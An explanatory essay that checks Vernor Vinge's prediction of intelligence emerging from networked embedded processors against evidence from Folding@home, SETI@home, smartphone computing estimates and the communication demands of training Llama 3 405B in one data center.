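# Why AI capability concentrated in large data centers and not in networked devices

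## Vinge's prediction of intelligence from embedded processors

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, suggested in 1993 that everyday objects might one day seem to wake up together. In 2010 he called a network of embedded processors a credible route to superhuman intelligence. An embedded processor is a small chip inside another product, such as a car or a thermostat, that runs or monitors it. By contrast, a few companies train the most capable AI systems of 2026, and mostly run them, in a small number of very large data centers.

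### What Vinge wrote

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, argued that technology would soon create minds greater than human, and that progress would then run away as those minds built still better ones. Vinge called this event the Singularity and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways to get there: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He mentioned embedded processors separately, in a parenthesis some pages later, when imagining how the Singularity's arrival might look. If networking has by then spread into "ubiquitous embedded systems", he wrote, "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened."

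Vinge's remark about embedded systems describes how the event would appear to people outside the research. Just before it, he guesses that a research project will cause the event, which will probably surprise even the researchers, who thought they were only adjusting some parameters. He kept the passage almost word for word in *Technological Singularity* (1993), the version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*.

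By 2005, Vinge was treating embedded processors as a separate path to superhuman intelligence. In notes for a talk at USENIX, a conference on computer systems, Vinge (2005) asked what would happen if "fine-grained distributed systems" succeeded on a grand scale, and answered that the physical world would awake. The notes come close to describing a mechanism, in which every object could identify and locate itself and communicate with nearby objects and, through them, with the whole world. Vinge used this scenario to illustrate a soft takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman intelligence takes years rather than the days or hours of a hard takeoff.

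Vinge uses the name Digital Gaia in his essay for the June 2008 issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* lists the essay's five scenarios: artificial intelligence, intelligence amplification through interfaces, biomedical enhancement, the Internet, and Digital Gaia, in which the network of embedded microprocessors becomes "sufficiently effective to be considered a superhuman being". The Internet scenario is defined in nearly the same way, except that the being includes humanity. In the abridged text of the issue, Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), Vinge expects some combination of the five and thinks Digital Gaia would be harder to deny than an intelligent Internet, because the everyday world would become so strange.

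Vinge did not explain why a great many connected processors should produce a mind. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, touched on this gap in the same issue. At a conference in 2007, Brooks had asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network of servers, probably the largest in the world at the time. According to Zorpette and Horgan, Norvig replied that it had not. This exchange is weak evidence, but it suggests that size and connection are not enough without some method that turns them into intelligence.

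Vinge gave Digital Gaia his warmest endorsement in July 2010, in a talk to a conference on applied AI. In his notes, Vinge (2010) described it as the extreme ubiquity of networked sensors, effectors (devices that act on the world) and logic, some of it free-standing and some of it inside people and their belongings. He wrote that it "seems a clearcut, credible path to the Singularity". He also pointed his audience to *Ventus*, a novel by Karl Schroeder that follows a conflict between "big iron" (slang for large central computers) and ubiquity into the far future, so he plainly knew there was a competing approach to scattered computing.

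Digital Gaia was one of four paths in Vinge's talk, all of them "concurrent and interacting", and he did not say which would win. AI came first among them, and he told the researchers in the room that he expected them to achieve everything AI optimists had hoped for. The rise of AI in data centers therefore does not refute his general forecast and may even support it, though it does put Digital Gaia in doubt.

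### Three premises

Vinge never broke the scenario down into claims that evidence could count against. The three premises here are a reconstruction for that purpose, and the wording is not his:

1. Capability comes from the number of small devices and the connections between them.
2. No single site or owner holds that capability.
3. Capability grows as the devices spread.

His 2008 definition comes close to stating the premise about number and connection. The other two premises are inferences from his description of objects that communicate with their neighbors, his contrast with large central computers, and his stress on ubiquity. All three have testable consequences. Enough small machines, suitably linked, should be able to do the work of a large central one. Closing any one building should reduce the system's capability only slightly. Selling another billion connected devices should make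 the whole system more capable, even if nobody builds a bigger central computer.

A weaker version of Vinge's idea could come true even if all its premises were false. If all phones, cars and household appliances passed their users' questions to the same few data centers and played back the answers, it would seem to those users that their artifacts had wakened, as Vinge's 1993 remark describes. But the intelligence would be in the data centers, and whoever ran them could switch it off.

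### The terms

At the end of the 1993 paper, Vinge predicted that superhuman minds would exchange information at rates far beyond speech or writing, and wondered about "rules for distinguishing self from others on the basis of bandwidth of connection". By that standard, whether a billion chips make up one mind or a billion depends on the bandwidth between them. His idea about selfhood was speculative, but bandwidth is also what matters most for where AI can run.

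A current AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers and a procedure for calculating with them. The numbers are called parameters, or weights, and their count is the model's size. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), published for lay readers by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, defines parameters as the learned values that determine how a model processes inputs and generates outputs. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unbelievable" might become "un", "believe" and "able". The model produces text by repeatedly predicting likely next tokens.

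In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text or other data through the model and adjusts its parameters a little at a time to improve its predictions. Inference, or serving, means using the finished model to answer questions. According to USCC, training often takes more computation than any other stage of building a model, especially for frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date.

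Engineers measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100 AI chip has a peak speed of nearly 10^15 FLOP/s. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites the International AI Safety Report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. One H100 at full speed would take about 3,200 years to do that much computation. Developers must therefore spread the work over thousands of chips, which must send each other their results.

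How well networked processors can work together depends on the bandwidth and latency of the links between them. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second, and latency is the time a message takes to arrive. A box of hard disks sent by mail has high bandwidth but also very high latency. Home computers on the public internet tend to have low bandwidth and high latency, as Allen, Knispel and colleagues (2013) explained in *The Einstein@Home Search for Radio Pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 Discovery*, based on their experience of running an astronomy project on volunteers' machines. Processors in a supercomputer reach one another's data within nanoseconds and at gigabytes per second. A volunteer's computer might connect once a week, which makes the latency up to fifteen orders of magnitude larger. If a project sends data to 100,000 volunteers through a connection of one gigabit per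 second, each of them gets an average of ten kilobits per second.

Whether slow links matter depends on the job, and here the useful measure is the compute-to-communication ratio: how much arithmetic a machine can do for each byte it must exchange. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* (2025), a textbook chapter by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, calls it arithmetic intensity and derives it from two times:

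computing time = FLOP in the job ÷ FLOP/s of the chip

communication time = bytes to move ÷ bandwidth of the link

If computation and communication can overlap, the chip stays busy unless communication takes longer, in which case it is idle part of the time. To keep the chip busy, a job's FLOP per byte communicated must be at least the chip's FLOP/s divided by the link's bandwidth.

The minimum FLOP per byte rises steeply as links get slower. Google's TPU v5e AI chip performs 1.97 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so a job needs about 240 FLOP per byte to keep it busy with data from its own memory. In an example from *How To Scale Your Model*, the link to a neighboring chip carries 45 gigabytes per second, which raises the minimum to about 4,400. On a home internet line of 100 megabits per second, it would be roughly 16 million. Slower chips need fewer FLOP per byte on the same link. *The Computational and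 Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing* (2006) considers a home PC of its day, with 10^9 FLOP/s and a line of one megabit per second, and finds that computing and downloading balance at 450 megabytes of data an hour, or 8,000 FLOP per byte. A faster processor on the same line would finish its arithmetic sooner and then have to wait for data.

Adding chips can run into the same limit. Each additional chip usually shortens the computing time but adds communication. *How to Scale Your Model* explains in its introduction that once communication takes longer than computing, speed no longer rises in proportion to the number of chips.

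In *Distributed Computing Economics* (2003), Jim Gray of Microsoft Research worked out which computations were worth sending over the internet. At the time, a dollar bought either a gigabyte of internet traffic or about ten trillion processor instructions, so a job broke even at 10,000 instructions per byte sent.

The first job is drawing the frames of an animated film. For *Toy Story 2*, Gray suggested, a server could receive 50 megabytes, compute for ten hours and send back a 200-megabyte picture. That comes to between 200,000 and 600,000 instructions per byte, well above break-even. More importantly, a machine can draw one frame without any data from the others. Thousands of machines could work for hours without exchanging anything, and a slow connection would delay them only a little at the beginning and the end. Programmers call such work "embarrassingly parallel", and Allen and colleagues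 consider only this kind of work suitable for volunteers' computers.

The other job simulates a crack spreading through a mechanical part. It took in about 100 megabytes, put out 10 gigabytes and used more than seven years of processor time, or over a million instructions per byte. Gray concluded that it had to run on a tightly connected cluster because of the traffic between the machines while they work, even though by that ratio it should be easier to distribute over a network than the film. In a simulation of this sort, each machine typically handles one region of the object, and what happens there depends on the stress in the regions next to it. The machines therefore swap values after every small step of simulated time, and none can move on until its neighbors' values arrive. For a job whose parts depend on one another, the ratio has to include every byte that passes between machines,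 as well as the input and output.

Latency can make the second kind of job impractically slow even if the messages are tiny. A million steps with a 50-millisecond delay at each would leave the machines idle for about 14 hours, regardless of bandwidth.

Gray wrote that networking inside a cluster cost a ten-thousandth as much as internet transport, and that his argument would fail if telecom prices ever fell faster than the cost of computing. His dollar figures are long out of date, but the distinction between the film and the crack does not depend on them.

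### The seven cases

Folding@home, which pools volunteers' home computers to simulate proteins, is the fairest test of the premise about the number and connection of processors, because the project can choose work that splits well. Llama 3 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter language model, is a harder test of the same premise. It shows whether training a large model splits into independent pieces, like drawing film frames, or requires processors to keep exchanging results, like simulating a crack. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, is a test of whether training can move to devices because the data stays there. If it can, more phones should mean a better model.

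Two cases concern inference, which takes place after training, when each user could in principle have a private copy of the model. The servers of the Chinese lab DeepSeek show how the cost of shared machines compares with the cost of a machine for every user. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's devices, shows how much of the work a phone can do itself and what it has to send to a data center.

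The cost, power use and ownership of Colossus 2, an AI data center, provide the most direct test of the premise that no single site or owner holds AI capability. Developers trained the language models Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B over the internet. These models test whether better methods can make up for slow links, and whether spreading training across machines also spreads control over the model.

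## Folding@home: what pooled home computers can and cannot do

In April 2020 Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reported a combined speed of about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers put together. It reached that speed without building a large data center because its researchers had divided their problem into pieces that volunteers' computers could work on independently.

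### How the work is divided

SETI@home used this method before Folding@home. Its screensaver for home PCs, released in May 1999, searched recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico for signals from other civilizations. Computers in Berkeley cut the recordings into 256 narrow frequency bands and each band into 107-second stretches (Moretti 2001, *Is anyone talking?*). Each piece, called a work unit, was about 350 kilobytes, which a telephone modem of the time could transfer in about two minutes. The screensaver searched the unit for hours, sent back a short list of candidate signals and fetched another. Different makes of PC gave slightly different results for the same calculation, so the server sent every unit to three volunteers and kept a candidate only if two of them agreed. This checking used about two-thirds of the donated computation.

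*SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the astronomers had roughly 10^15 FLOP/s of computing power from more than 100,000 home computers, enough to test each recording for 123,000 rates of frequency drift. But everything they recorded had to pass through home internet connections, which restricted the search to a band 2.5 megahertz wide. The volunteers' computers also did only the first stage of the analysis. The companion paper, *SETI@home: Data Analysis and Findings* (2025), reports that the project used a computing cluster in Hanover for the later stage, which removes interference and looks for signals that recur over the years.

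Folding@home, which started in October 2000, had a job that looks much harder to split. Stretches of radio recording can be analyzed separately, but each position of a moving protein follows from the one before. A PC of the time could simulate about one nanosecond of motion per day, according to *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009), so a single microsecond would have taken nearly three years. Adding more PCs does not speed up one such simulation unless they cooperate on every step.

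The researchers got around this by running many short simulations from different starting shapes and combining them statistically. They sorted the shapes that turned up into a few thousand states and counted how often a simulation passed from one state to another. These counts, converted into probabilities, form a matrix T. If π is the long-run share of time the protein spends in each state, then π = πT, and solving this equation gives the protein's overall behavior. The resulting Markov state model can describe processes that take longer than any of the simulations used to build it.

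A volunteer's machine contacts the server only to fetch a work unit and to return the result. In between, it works alone for tens of minutes to a few days (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021, *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*). If the machine never returns the unit, the server gives it to another volunteer.

Some of the research needed frequent coordination, and for the coronavirus's spike protein that part ran in a data center. To find good starting shapes, Zimmerman and colleagues ran 22 short simulations, built a model from them, picked the most promising shapes and started the next 22 simulations from those. They did this for 22 rounds on Microsoft's cloud, simulating about 19 microseconds in total. Folding@home then ran more than 1,100 microseconds of independent simulation starting from shapes from these rounds, so the coordinated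 part made up less than 2 percent of the total simulated time.

### The peak of 2020

About 30,000 devices were taking part in Folding@home at the beginning of 2020. After the project announced that it would simulate the proteins of the new coronavirus, more than 400,000 devices joined within two weeks, according to its *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!* Within three months, over a million devices were taking part.

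The project's own servers could not keep up. Greg Bowman, its director, said in a report carried by IPS News that they had easily handled three to five times the usual traffic but could not handle twenty times. The project had six servers at Washington University and some at partner sites, and so much finished work was arriving that it stopped sending out new units. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies helped it expand. The project could lose a volunteer with little effect, but it depended on a handful of central machines, and trouble there idled volunteers around the world.

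Folding@home's reported peak speed is an estimate. Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020) quotes the project's April 13 announcement of about 2.4 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP/s), and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the peak as 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The project could not measure its speed directly, so it counted devices and multiplied by an assumed speed for each. In March, the published total included every device that had returned work in the previous 50 days, whether or not it was still switched on, as Shilov noted in *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (2020).

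Zimmerman and colleagues counted only the devices that took part within a three-day window and assumed slow hardware. They estimated a peak of 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s, from about 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million ordinary processor cores. That is less than half the announced figure but five times the speed of Summit, then the fastest supercomputer.

Both totals also use a generous method of counting operations. A graphics processor can calculate an exponential in effectively one operation, but Folding@home credits it with the roughly 20 that an ordinary PC processor would need. The project's *FLOPS* page puts the overall effect at about a factor of two. With the device speeds that Zimmerman and colleagues assumed, the peak is about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s if only the operations the hardware performs are counted. The pool also included some supercomputers, so not all of this computing power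 came from home PCs. The pool was faster than Summit on any of these counts, but the comparison with all 500 supercomputers depends on the most generous one.

The volunteers produced 0.1 seconds of simulated protein motion in total, which Zimmerman and colleagues called unprecedented. In the simulations, the spike protein opened much wider than researchers had seen in experiments. The simulations also revealed more than 50 hidden pockets in viral and human proteins where a drug might bind.

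By October 2025 Folding@home had fallen to about 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, around 1 percent of its announced peak. *Structural biology in the age of X-ray free-electron lasers and exascale computing* reports that Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee, had reached 1.19 × 10^18 FLOP/s with about 9,400 computing nodes in 74 cabinets. Frontier's operators can also count on that speed from month to month, while Folding@home's speed depends on how much computing power its volunteers choose to contribute.

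### Arithmetic per byte

SETI@home's figures show that slow connections matter little for this kind of work. *Taking Part in the Search* (Ward, 2001) lists results from a team of National Space Society volunteers, whose busiest members averaged 10 to 27 hours of processor time per work unit. Transferring a unit over a telephone line took two minutes, so their computers spent 300 to 800 times as long computing as communicating.

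Converting this into FLOP per byte requires a guess at the speed of the PCs. If they sustained between 10^8 and 10^9 FLOP/s, a work unit required 10 million to 270 million FLOP per byte sent. In 2003, Gray put the break-even point for sending a job over the internet at 10,000 instructions per byte, so SETI@home exceeded it by a factor of at least 1,000.

Folding@home's run times and device speeds are public, but the file size is an assumption. The largest coronavirus system had about 450,000 atoms, including the surrounding water. Storing a position and a velocity for each atom takes about 11 megabytes, so 10 to 100 megabytes seems a reasonable range for all the data sent and returned per work unit. A graphics processor working at 1.67 × 10^12 FLOP/s would then perform 30 million FLOP per byte on a half-hour unit with 100 megabytes of data, and 14 billion on a day-long unit with 10 megabytes.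 Keeping that processor busy over a home connection of 60 megabits per second requires only about 220,000 FLOP per byte.

These ratios depend on running each simulation on one machine rather than splitting it among several. The atoms in a simulation push and pull on one another, so the program has to recalculate the forces at every step, which covers about four femtoseconds (millionths of a nanosecond). A run of 40 nanoseconds has ten million steps. If computers in several homes shared the run and each step required a 50-millisecond exchange, they would spend nearly six days waiting for messages.

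### All the world's smartphones

Folding@home had about a million devices at its peak, but there are billions of smartphones. To compare their combined computing power with that of the chips in AI data centers, this section uses Epoch AI's estimate that the world's stock of AI chips in late 2025 was about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The stock has grown since, so the comparison overstates the phones' relative computing power.

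Nobody has measured the phones' total, and every input in the table is an assumption. Speeds are peak rates for 16-bit arithmetic, also the basis for the H100's rating of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, averaged across cheap and old phones as well as new ones. The lower rows adjust for the hours a phone is plugged in and idle, and for the share of its peak speed it can sustain without overheating.

| | Low | Middle | High |
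|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones in use | 4 billion | 5 billion | 6 billion |
| Average peak speed, FLOP/s | 3 × 10^11 | 10^12 | 5 × 10^12 |
| Total in H100-equivalents | 1.2 million | 5 million | 30 million |
| Share of the late-2025 AI chip stock | 8% | 32% | 190% |
| Share of the day available | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Share of peak speed sustained | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Usable total in H100-equivalents | 24,000 | 375,000 | 4.5 million |

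On paper, the phones have between one-twelfth and twice the arithmetic capacity of all AI chips combined. The range is wide mainly because the phones' average speed is so uncertain. Even the low estimate is four times the capacity of the largest single data centers of late 2025, which had about 300,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI.

Limited availability and heat make most of the phones' computing power unusable. Few owners would let someone else's computation heat their phone and drain its battery. Rosetta@home, another protein project, moved to Android phones in 2015 and runs on them while they recharge, as described in *Better together*. A phone also has no fan, so it must slow down after a few minutes of heavy work. In the middle case, even if every smartphone owner on Earth took part, the usable total would fall to 375,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly one very large data center.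 If one in a hundred took part, which is still fifty times as many devices as Folding@home had, the total would be under 4,000.

Data-center chips also run below their peak speed. Epoch AI assumes they achieve about 30 percent of it in training. But phones running the same software would have similar losses in addition to those in the table.

Memory is a different obstacle, because adding phones does not increase the memory of any one of them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while a phone might be able to spare four. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so it would have to be split across at least 50 phones, which would constantly have to pass intermediate results to one another. A protein simulation of a few hundred thousand atoms needs far less memory, which is part of why home computers could handle it.

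### When the machines have to agree

Volunteers can train AI models if the models are small and separate. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) describes MLC@Home, a project that trains many independent models with no direct communication between participants. This is the SETI@home scheme with a different program inside the work unit. The paper points out that training one shared model takes much more communication, and that a failed piece of the job has no natural way to restart.

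Using more, smaller machines makes this worse. Suppose a thousand phones share the training examples that one H100 would otherwise process. Each phone does a thousandth of the arithmetic, but in the simplest method it still has to send corrections for the entire model, so the FLOP per byte falls a thousandfold. In Folding@home, by contrast, each extra machine gets its own work unit and leaves the other machines' ratio unchanged.

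Unreliable machines also do more damage when other machines have to wait for them. A network fault in Folding@home delays one work unit, but in training it can disrupt a round of averaging across all participants. Diskin and colleagues found that with several hundred active volunteers, most training steps had at least one participant with network trouble, so without precautions these rounds would fail more often than they succeeded.

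A shortage of processors outside data centers cannot by itself explain why AI training concentrated in them. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at Folding@home's announced 2020 peak would amount to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4 or Llama 3, which appeared three and four years later. The more cautious speed estimate from Zimmerman and colleagues would still give nearly 10^25 FLOP. Folding@home could use this capacity because protein simulation splits into independent parts.

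## Llama 3 405B: why training takes place in one building

In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100 chips in a single data-center building. The model is old now, but few developers have published as much about how they trained a large one. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes how the chips were arranged and how fast the links between them were, and lists what broke. These details make it possible to estimate how the same job would have gone on home computers.

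### Why one large model and not many small ones

Scattered computers can train many small, separate models, as they do in the volunteer project MLC@Home. Developers instead put their computation into one large model because a small model stops improving sooner, no matter how much text it trains on.

They measure this with the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Lower is better. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a study from DeepMind, described the loss with a formula:

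L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss of an ideal model, which is above zero because no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size. B/D^b is the loss added by limited data, and it is the only term that more text reduces.

DeepMind estimated the five constants from more than 400 models, but the fit was faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colors of a published chart and got different constants. DeepMind's fitting program had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made it stop before it reached the best values. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error, shifting the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The original constants implied that a developer should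 use about 70 tokens of text per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used for its model Chinchilla.

With unlimited text the data penalty vanishes, so the lowest loss a model can reach is E + A/N^a.

| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
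| Lowest loss with 3 billion parameters | 1.94 | 2.06 |
| Lowest loss with 405 billion parameters | 1.74 | 1.86 |

The correction raises both losses but leaves the gap between them at 0.20. With that gap, the larger model typically gives the right token a probability about 22 percent higher than the smaller model does.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so Meta's budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP was enough to train the 405-billion-parameter model on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives a loss of 1.89 for that model and amount of text, below the 2.06 that a 3-billion-parameter model could reach with unlimited text.

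These losses are only illustrative, because the constants were fitted to DeepMind's text and tokens rather than Meta's. The largest models in that fit also had only about 16 billion parameters, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated. Meta fitted its own curves, using models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters. Extrapolating these curves to the full compute budget gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta built.

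A difference of 0.20 in loss matters because loss is a good guide to what a model can do. Meta's researchers used the relationship between loss and scores on ARC Challenge, a test of school science questions, to forecast the 405-billion-parameter model's score before training it. The forecast was only slightly too low.

### Why averaging small models does not close the gap

With the same computation, Meta could have trained an ensemble of 135 models, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same text and averaged their predictions. By the corrected formula, each would reach a loss of 2.09. Averaging would have to remove nearly three-quarters of the loss above E to match the single large model.

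Averaging removes only the errors on which the members disagree. Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, write the error of an ensemble of K models as

error = bias² + variance/K

Variance comes from the random numbers that each model started with, and averaging more models reduces it. Bias is the error that all the models share. If a 3-billion-parameter model has no room for some obscure fact, 135 such models will probably all lack it, and so will their average.

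Ruben and colleagues proved that, for a simplified kind of model, dividing a fixed number of parameters among several models always gives a higher error than putting them all in one well-tuned model. The difference can be slight when the models have more parameters than training examples. Llama 3 405B was roughly the opposite case, with about 39 training tokens per parameter.

Experiments on real language models mostly agree with the proof. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared pairs and triples of models with single models of the same total size, and most of the ensembles had higher loss. But the gap narrowed as the models grew, because disagreement among members falls more slowly with size than the error they share. If both trends continue, ensembles above some size will have lower loss than single models. The members would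 need to be trained separately from the start, because models that share the first half of their training lose about 63 percent of their disagreement, and with it most of the benefit of averaging.

Ensembles already do better than single models when text is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, which they reused many times. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than they projected for a single model of unlimited size. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) also found that, with reused text, ensembles of four models had losses 0.12 to 0.20 lower than single models of the same total size.

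This is the best argument for training small models separately, and it may get stronger. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used for training grows fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by 3 percent. But Llama 3 405B was trained on nearly 80,000 times as much text as their main experiments used, and their best recipe makes each model in the ensemble larger as well as adding more models. An ensemble built that way at the scale of the most advanced models could still include models too large for a home computer.

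### One step on 16,384 chips

Training repeats one step many times. The chips process a batch of text, compute the gradient, which is a list of small corrections, one for each parameter, and apply the corrections before starting the next batch. For most of the run, Meta used batches of 16 million tokens, in sequences of 8,192 tokens, and the whole run took about a million steps.

No single chip can do this alone. At two bytes each, 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80. Training also needs memory for the gradient, for intermediate results and for running averages that guide the corrections. Meta's engineers spread each copy of the model over 128 chips and ran 128 copies at once, combining three ways of dividing the work:

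8 chips per matrix × 16 groups of layers × 128 copies = 16,384 chips

Nearly all of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying large matrices. Tensor parallelism divides these matrices among the eight chips in one server, so that each chip computes part of every product. The chips have to combine their parts after every one or two multiplications. No other method requires such frequent communication, so Meta kept it inside the server, where links are fastest.

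Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers, the stages of calculation that a token passes through in turn. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, which were split across a chain of 16 servers, with seven layers each on the first and last servers and eight on each of the others. Each server passed its results to the next, and in the second half of the step the corrections travelled back along the chain. If only one sequence went through at a time, 15 of the 16 servers would be idle, so Meta fed in many sequences one after another. Servers still had to wait while the chain filled and emptied. With 16 sequences, the wait would equal 15/16 of the computing time. Meta shortened it by giving each server several smaller groups of layers from different parts of the model.

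Data parallelism divides the batch among copies of the model. Each of the 128 copies received 16 sequences and processed them independently. For the last part of training, which used sequences of up to 131,072 tokens, the engineers also divided each sequence among 16 sets of chips, a method called context parallelism.

At the end of the step, each copy has a gradient based only on its own 16 sequences. All the copies must use the sum of the 128 gradients, or they would gradually become different models. An operation called an all-reduce gives every copy this sum. In one common version, each copy handles 1/128 of the gradient. It collects that slice from the other 127 copies, adds them to its own and sends the total to all of them.

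*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates the minimum traffic when machines pass partial sums to one another. For each parameter, N machines need N − 1 messages to combine their contributions in one place and another N − 1 to send the result to the other machines. Each machine therefore receives an average of 2(N − 1)/N numbers per parameter, which is one for two machines, 1.98 for 128, and never more than two.

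Meta's chips sustained about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, or 41 percent of their peak. At that speed, a full batch takes about six seconds. The slowest chip sets the pace, because no copy can start the next step before it has the complete sum. According to Meta's report, one slow chip could hold up thousands of others while appearing to be only a slow connection. The whole run also slowed by 1 to 2 percent around midday, when the heat made chips lower their speed.

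### The same step over home connections

Links get much slower with distance. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), who built a system for training over the internet, describe speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in one server, tens of gigabytes per second between servers, and hundreds of megabits per second between homes. In Meta's cluster, the links between servers carried 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second. The table shows how long each kind of link takes to send one complete gradient for Llama 3 405B. That gradient is 405 billion numbers at two bytes each, or 810 gigabytes.

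| Link | Bandwidth | Latency | Time to send 810 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a server | Hundreds of gigabytes per second | Microseconds | A few seconds |
| Between servers | 50 gigabytes per second | Up to tens of microseconds | 16 seconds |
| Home connection, 200 megabits per second | 0.025 gigabytes per second | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | 9 hours |

The cluster is even faster in practice because the 128 chips that hold one copy of the model send their shares at the same time. Each share is 6.3 gigabytes and takes about an eighth of a second to send. Meta's exchange was slower because its chips sent four bytes per number instead of two, and the top layer of the network had only a seventh of the capacity needed to carry every chip's traffic at full speed. Even so, an exchange should take seconds at most, and the chips can do much of it while computing.

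Nine hours is the time for one transfer in one direction. In an all-reduce, a home computer would have to receive nearly two numbers per parameter and send as many, which would take 18 hours even if its line were equally fast both ways. At that rate, a million steps would take about 2,000 years.

Recruiting more homes would not help. The arithmetic in one step is 6 FLOP × parameters × tokens in the batch, while each machine has to receive about 4 bytes × parameters. A step cannot finish before the exchange does, so the speed of the whole pool is at most

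1.5 × tokens in the batch × bandwidth of one connection

The limit does not depend on the number of parameters, which cancels out, or on the number of machines. With Meta's batch and a connection of 200 megabits per second, it is 6.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about the combined speed of one and a half of Meta's 16,384 chips. A million home computers could not exceed this limit, even if each had room for the entire model.

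The formula also shows that machines could reduce the communication burden by processing more text between exchanges or sending less data in each one. Developers who train over the internet do both. Enlarging the batch helps only up to a point. Beyond the critical batch size, extra text improves the gradient very little, so the additional computation is mostly wasted.

Dividing the model among homes would spare each one from storing all of it, but the same slow links would still limit training. If the model is split by layers, each home must send the next 16,384 numbers per token, or 268 megabytes per sequence. At 200 megabits per second, each transfer takes 11 seconds, and a chain of 16 homes needs 15 transfers in each direction. Splitting the matrices requires less data per message but far more messages. With four exchanges per layer, a pass forward and back through 126 layers takes about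 500 exchanges. At 50 milliseconds each, the machines would spend 25 seconds waiting for messages.

Newer models often add another kind of division. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Expert parallelism puts the experts on different chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model of this type, calculates how fast the links between them must be. Sending a token to an expert and back takes 3h bytes and gives the expert 6hd FLOP of work, where h is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token and d is the width of the expert. The ratio of work to data is therefore 2d, or 6,144 FLOP per byte for the larger version of the model. At that ratio, one gigabyte per second is enough for a chip that does 6.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and the report advises chip makers that more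 bandwidth brings little benefit. A home connection of 200 megabits per second would be enough for only 1.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, less than the peak speed of a cheap smartphone.

### Breakdowns

Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of training. It had planned 47 of them, for example to update software. The other 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused 78 percent of these, most often in the H100 chips or their memory. The run still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training, because Meta regularly saved its state and software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant help from engineers.

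One failure about every three hours among 16,384 chips is equivalent to one failure per chip every 5.8 years. Home computers are far less reliable. If each of 16,384 home machines dropped out once a day, the group would lose one about every five seconds, before it could finish a six-second training step.

The usual software for training large models cannot continue when a machine leaves. According to Avraham and colleagues, it fixes the list of participants at the start. If one disappears during an exchange, the others wait until a time limit expires, and then the whole job stops and has to restart from its last saved state. They write that if machines left every few minutes, such a run would make little progress between restarts.

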